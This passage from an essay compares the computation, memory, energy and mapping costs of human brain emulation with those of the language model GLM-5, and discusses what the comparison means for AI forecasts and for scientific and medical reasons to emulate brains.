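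Much of the brain works on such things, so counting all of its computation toward a mathematics question overstates the gap. But even if only a tenth of the brain's activity contributed to the answer, modeling that tenth would take 10^18 FLOP/s at level 4, which is 250,000 times GLM-5's figure. An emulator could not safely drop the other nine tenths anyway, because nobody knows how to separate them from the tenth that contributes.

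The comparison is also generous to emulation, because no human-scale simulation yet learns continually or controls a body. The only reason to expect these abilities from emulation is that an accurate copy of a brain should have them.

### Where the factor of 2.5 million comes from

The gap between GLM-5 and the corrected level 4 figure has three parts:

- Connections: 10^15 synapses / 4 × 10^10 active parameters = 25,000
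- Operations per connection per step: 10 / 2 = 5
- Steps per second: 1,000 / 50 = 20

The emulation uses much of this computation on inactive synapses. An event-driven program avoids most of that, so it needs only 2,500 times as much computation as GLM-5. At level 5, the program also has to simulate the ion channels, which multiplies the corrected level 4 figure by another thousand.

In a patch of membrane, currents from different synapses add together because charge accumulates, and the voltage fades because the membrane leaks. To emulate this, a graphics chip has to represent each current as a number, look up how fast the channels open, and calculate the new voltage 10,000 times a second.

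Laydevant and colleagues, who are physicists, argue that successful algorithms use what their hardware does well. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, searched up to 200 million positions a second on purpose-built chips, something no human player could do. Graphics chips are very good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what the neural networks behind modern AI do. Laydevant and colleagues conclude that making a physical system do something it is poorly suited to will always lower its performance.

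A modern graphics chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a person with pencil and paper took ten seconds over each operation, it would take 10^16 people to keep up with the chip. That number is a very poor estimate of what people need in order to think, just as the computation required to solve ion-channel equations on a chip is a poor estimate of what a chip needs in order to do mathematics.

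Their essay is an opinion piece that mainly concerns engineers who build brain-like chips, but it also suggests how emulation could take less computation. They describe an early artificial retina that easily copied the eye's logarithmic response to light, because transistors can respond in the same way. Chips with suitable physics might do the same for parts of a neuron, so the gap on graphics chips need not apply to every machine. But a chip that copied membranes well would still have to store one person's synapses and keep changing them.

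The real gap is also larger than the gap in FLOP, because an emulation uses hardware less efficiently. A company that serves GLM-5 to a thousand people at once can fetch a parameter from memory once and use it for many of them. Emulations of different people can't share synapses in this way, because each person's are different. An emulation also has to deliver spikes to scattered memory addresses, which is partly why the simulations on Fugaku and LineShine reached only about 1 or 2% of their machines' full speed. The roadmap estimates that a level 4 emulation needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, about 10,000 times what GLM-5's parameters take up at one byte each.

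### Twenty watts

The brain has the advantage in energy. It runs on about 20 watts, while Nvidia's H100, the chip in xAI's first Colossus cluster, draws up to 700 watts. At its peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, the chip performs 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. At that efficiency:

| What runs | Power | Equivalent in brains |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 at 50 tokens a second | 3 watts | 0.14 |
| Level 4 | 7 megawatts | 350,000 |
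| Level 5 | 7 gigawatts | 350 million |

These figures are too low for both kinds of program because they leave out cooling and assume that the chips run at full speed. At a tenth of peak speed, GLM-5 would need about 28 watts, slightly more than a brain. At 1% of peak speed, which the LineShine simulation reached, the level 4 emulation would need 700 megawatts.

A language model writing text therefore uses roughly as much power as a person's brain, though the brain is also handling vision, balance and learning. Simulating a brain would take far more power than either. The brain's efficiency relative to a chip depends on how much computation we attribute to it. At 10^19 FLOP/s, a brain would be about 350,000 times as efficient as an H100, but at 10^15 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is probably enough for the brain's tasks, it would be 35 times as efficient.

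Laydevant and colleagues cite an estimate that the brain uses about 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation. By that estimate, a simulation that counts only arithmetic leaves out the activity that uses far more of the brain's energy.

The brain's advantage in energy is clearer for learning. At the H100's peak efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 19 million kilowatt-hours. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years, over 5,000 times less. But a company can run any number of copies of a model after training it once, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

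### What follows for forecasts

If an emulation at some level of detail worked, its computation would be enough for a machine with all the abilities of the person it copied. That amount would therefore be an upper limit on what AI needs to match that person. Machines might match people before computers can simulate brains, so forecasters are wrong to treat an emulation's computation as a lower limit.

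Under the roadmap's slower trend, $1 million would buy enough processing power for level 5 in 2068. Sandberg and Bostrom meant this as a date for emulation. It would have been a poor forecast for AI, because language models already do contest mathematics and day-long programming tasks with a tiny fraction of that computation. The same was already true of learned models in narrower fields, such as protein folding and the weather.

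The figures cover tasks that models already do, and those may be the tasks that suit graphics chips best, so the gap doesn't prove that every human ability will need little computation. Multiplying GLM-5's computation by some small number to allow for judgement, continual learning and movement would be a guess.

Forecasts based only on hardware also miss improvements in algorithms. Kaplan writes that these have accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years, although computing power may still be the most important resource for research. 机器之心 reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were equally good at predicting text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Better algorithms can quickly reduce the computation a machine needs for a given function, but a level 5 emulation must keep simulating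 its ion channels until someone shows that a simpler model is good enough.

Emulation is therefore unlikely to arrive before AI that can do most of the same work. At peak speed, xAI's Colossus campus could run about 70 human emulations at level 4, for a capital cost of roughly $700 million each. If each of its 670,000 chips has 80 gigabytes of memory, as the H100 does, the campus could hold only six emulations. The same peak speed could run about 175 million copies of GLM-5, although memory and communication limits would reduce that number too.

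Emulation also requires mapping the brain, a cost that AI developers don't face. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at about $100 in recent projects on larval zebrafish, down from $16,500 for the original roundworm map. At $100 each, reconstructing the human brain's 10^11 neurons would cost $10 trillion. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show its synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. Better AI is already reducing the labour of tracing neurons, so emulation may well become affordable because AI came first. A long halt to AI development could allow emulation to come first, but only if work on emulation continued and was funded.

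### Reasons to emulate a brain anyway

Replacing workers, Hanson's main use for emulations, is hard to defend at these prices. Zanichelli and colleagues give other reasons to build them. Many scientists want a model in which they can follow how memories and decisions arise from circuits, and change one part at a time. Clinicians hope to test treatments for neurological and psychiatric disorders without the time and expense of trials in patients. A language model can't serve either purpose, because it has no synapses to study or for a drug to act on. These brain models don't have to run in real time or include a whole human brain, so the computing cost is much less of an obstacle. But a model used for drug trials must include the chemistry that the drug changes, which may require more detail than copying ordinary behaviour.

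Some people also hope that AI systems built like human brains would be easier to align with human values. This is a weaker reason to build emulations if they arrive after powerful AI, since developers would by then have had to make other systems safe. An emulation with slightly wrong rules also might not keep the values of the person it copied.

A language model needs less computation than an emulation, but it can't replace one for people who want to preserve an individual, because it has no access to memories that the person never wrote down. Only an emulation could recover those memories from the brain, if the scan had recorded whatever stores them.
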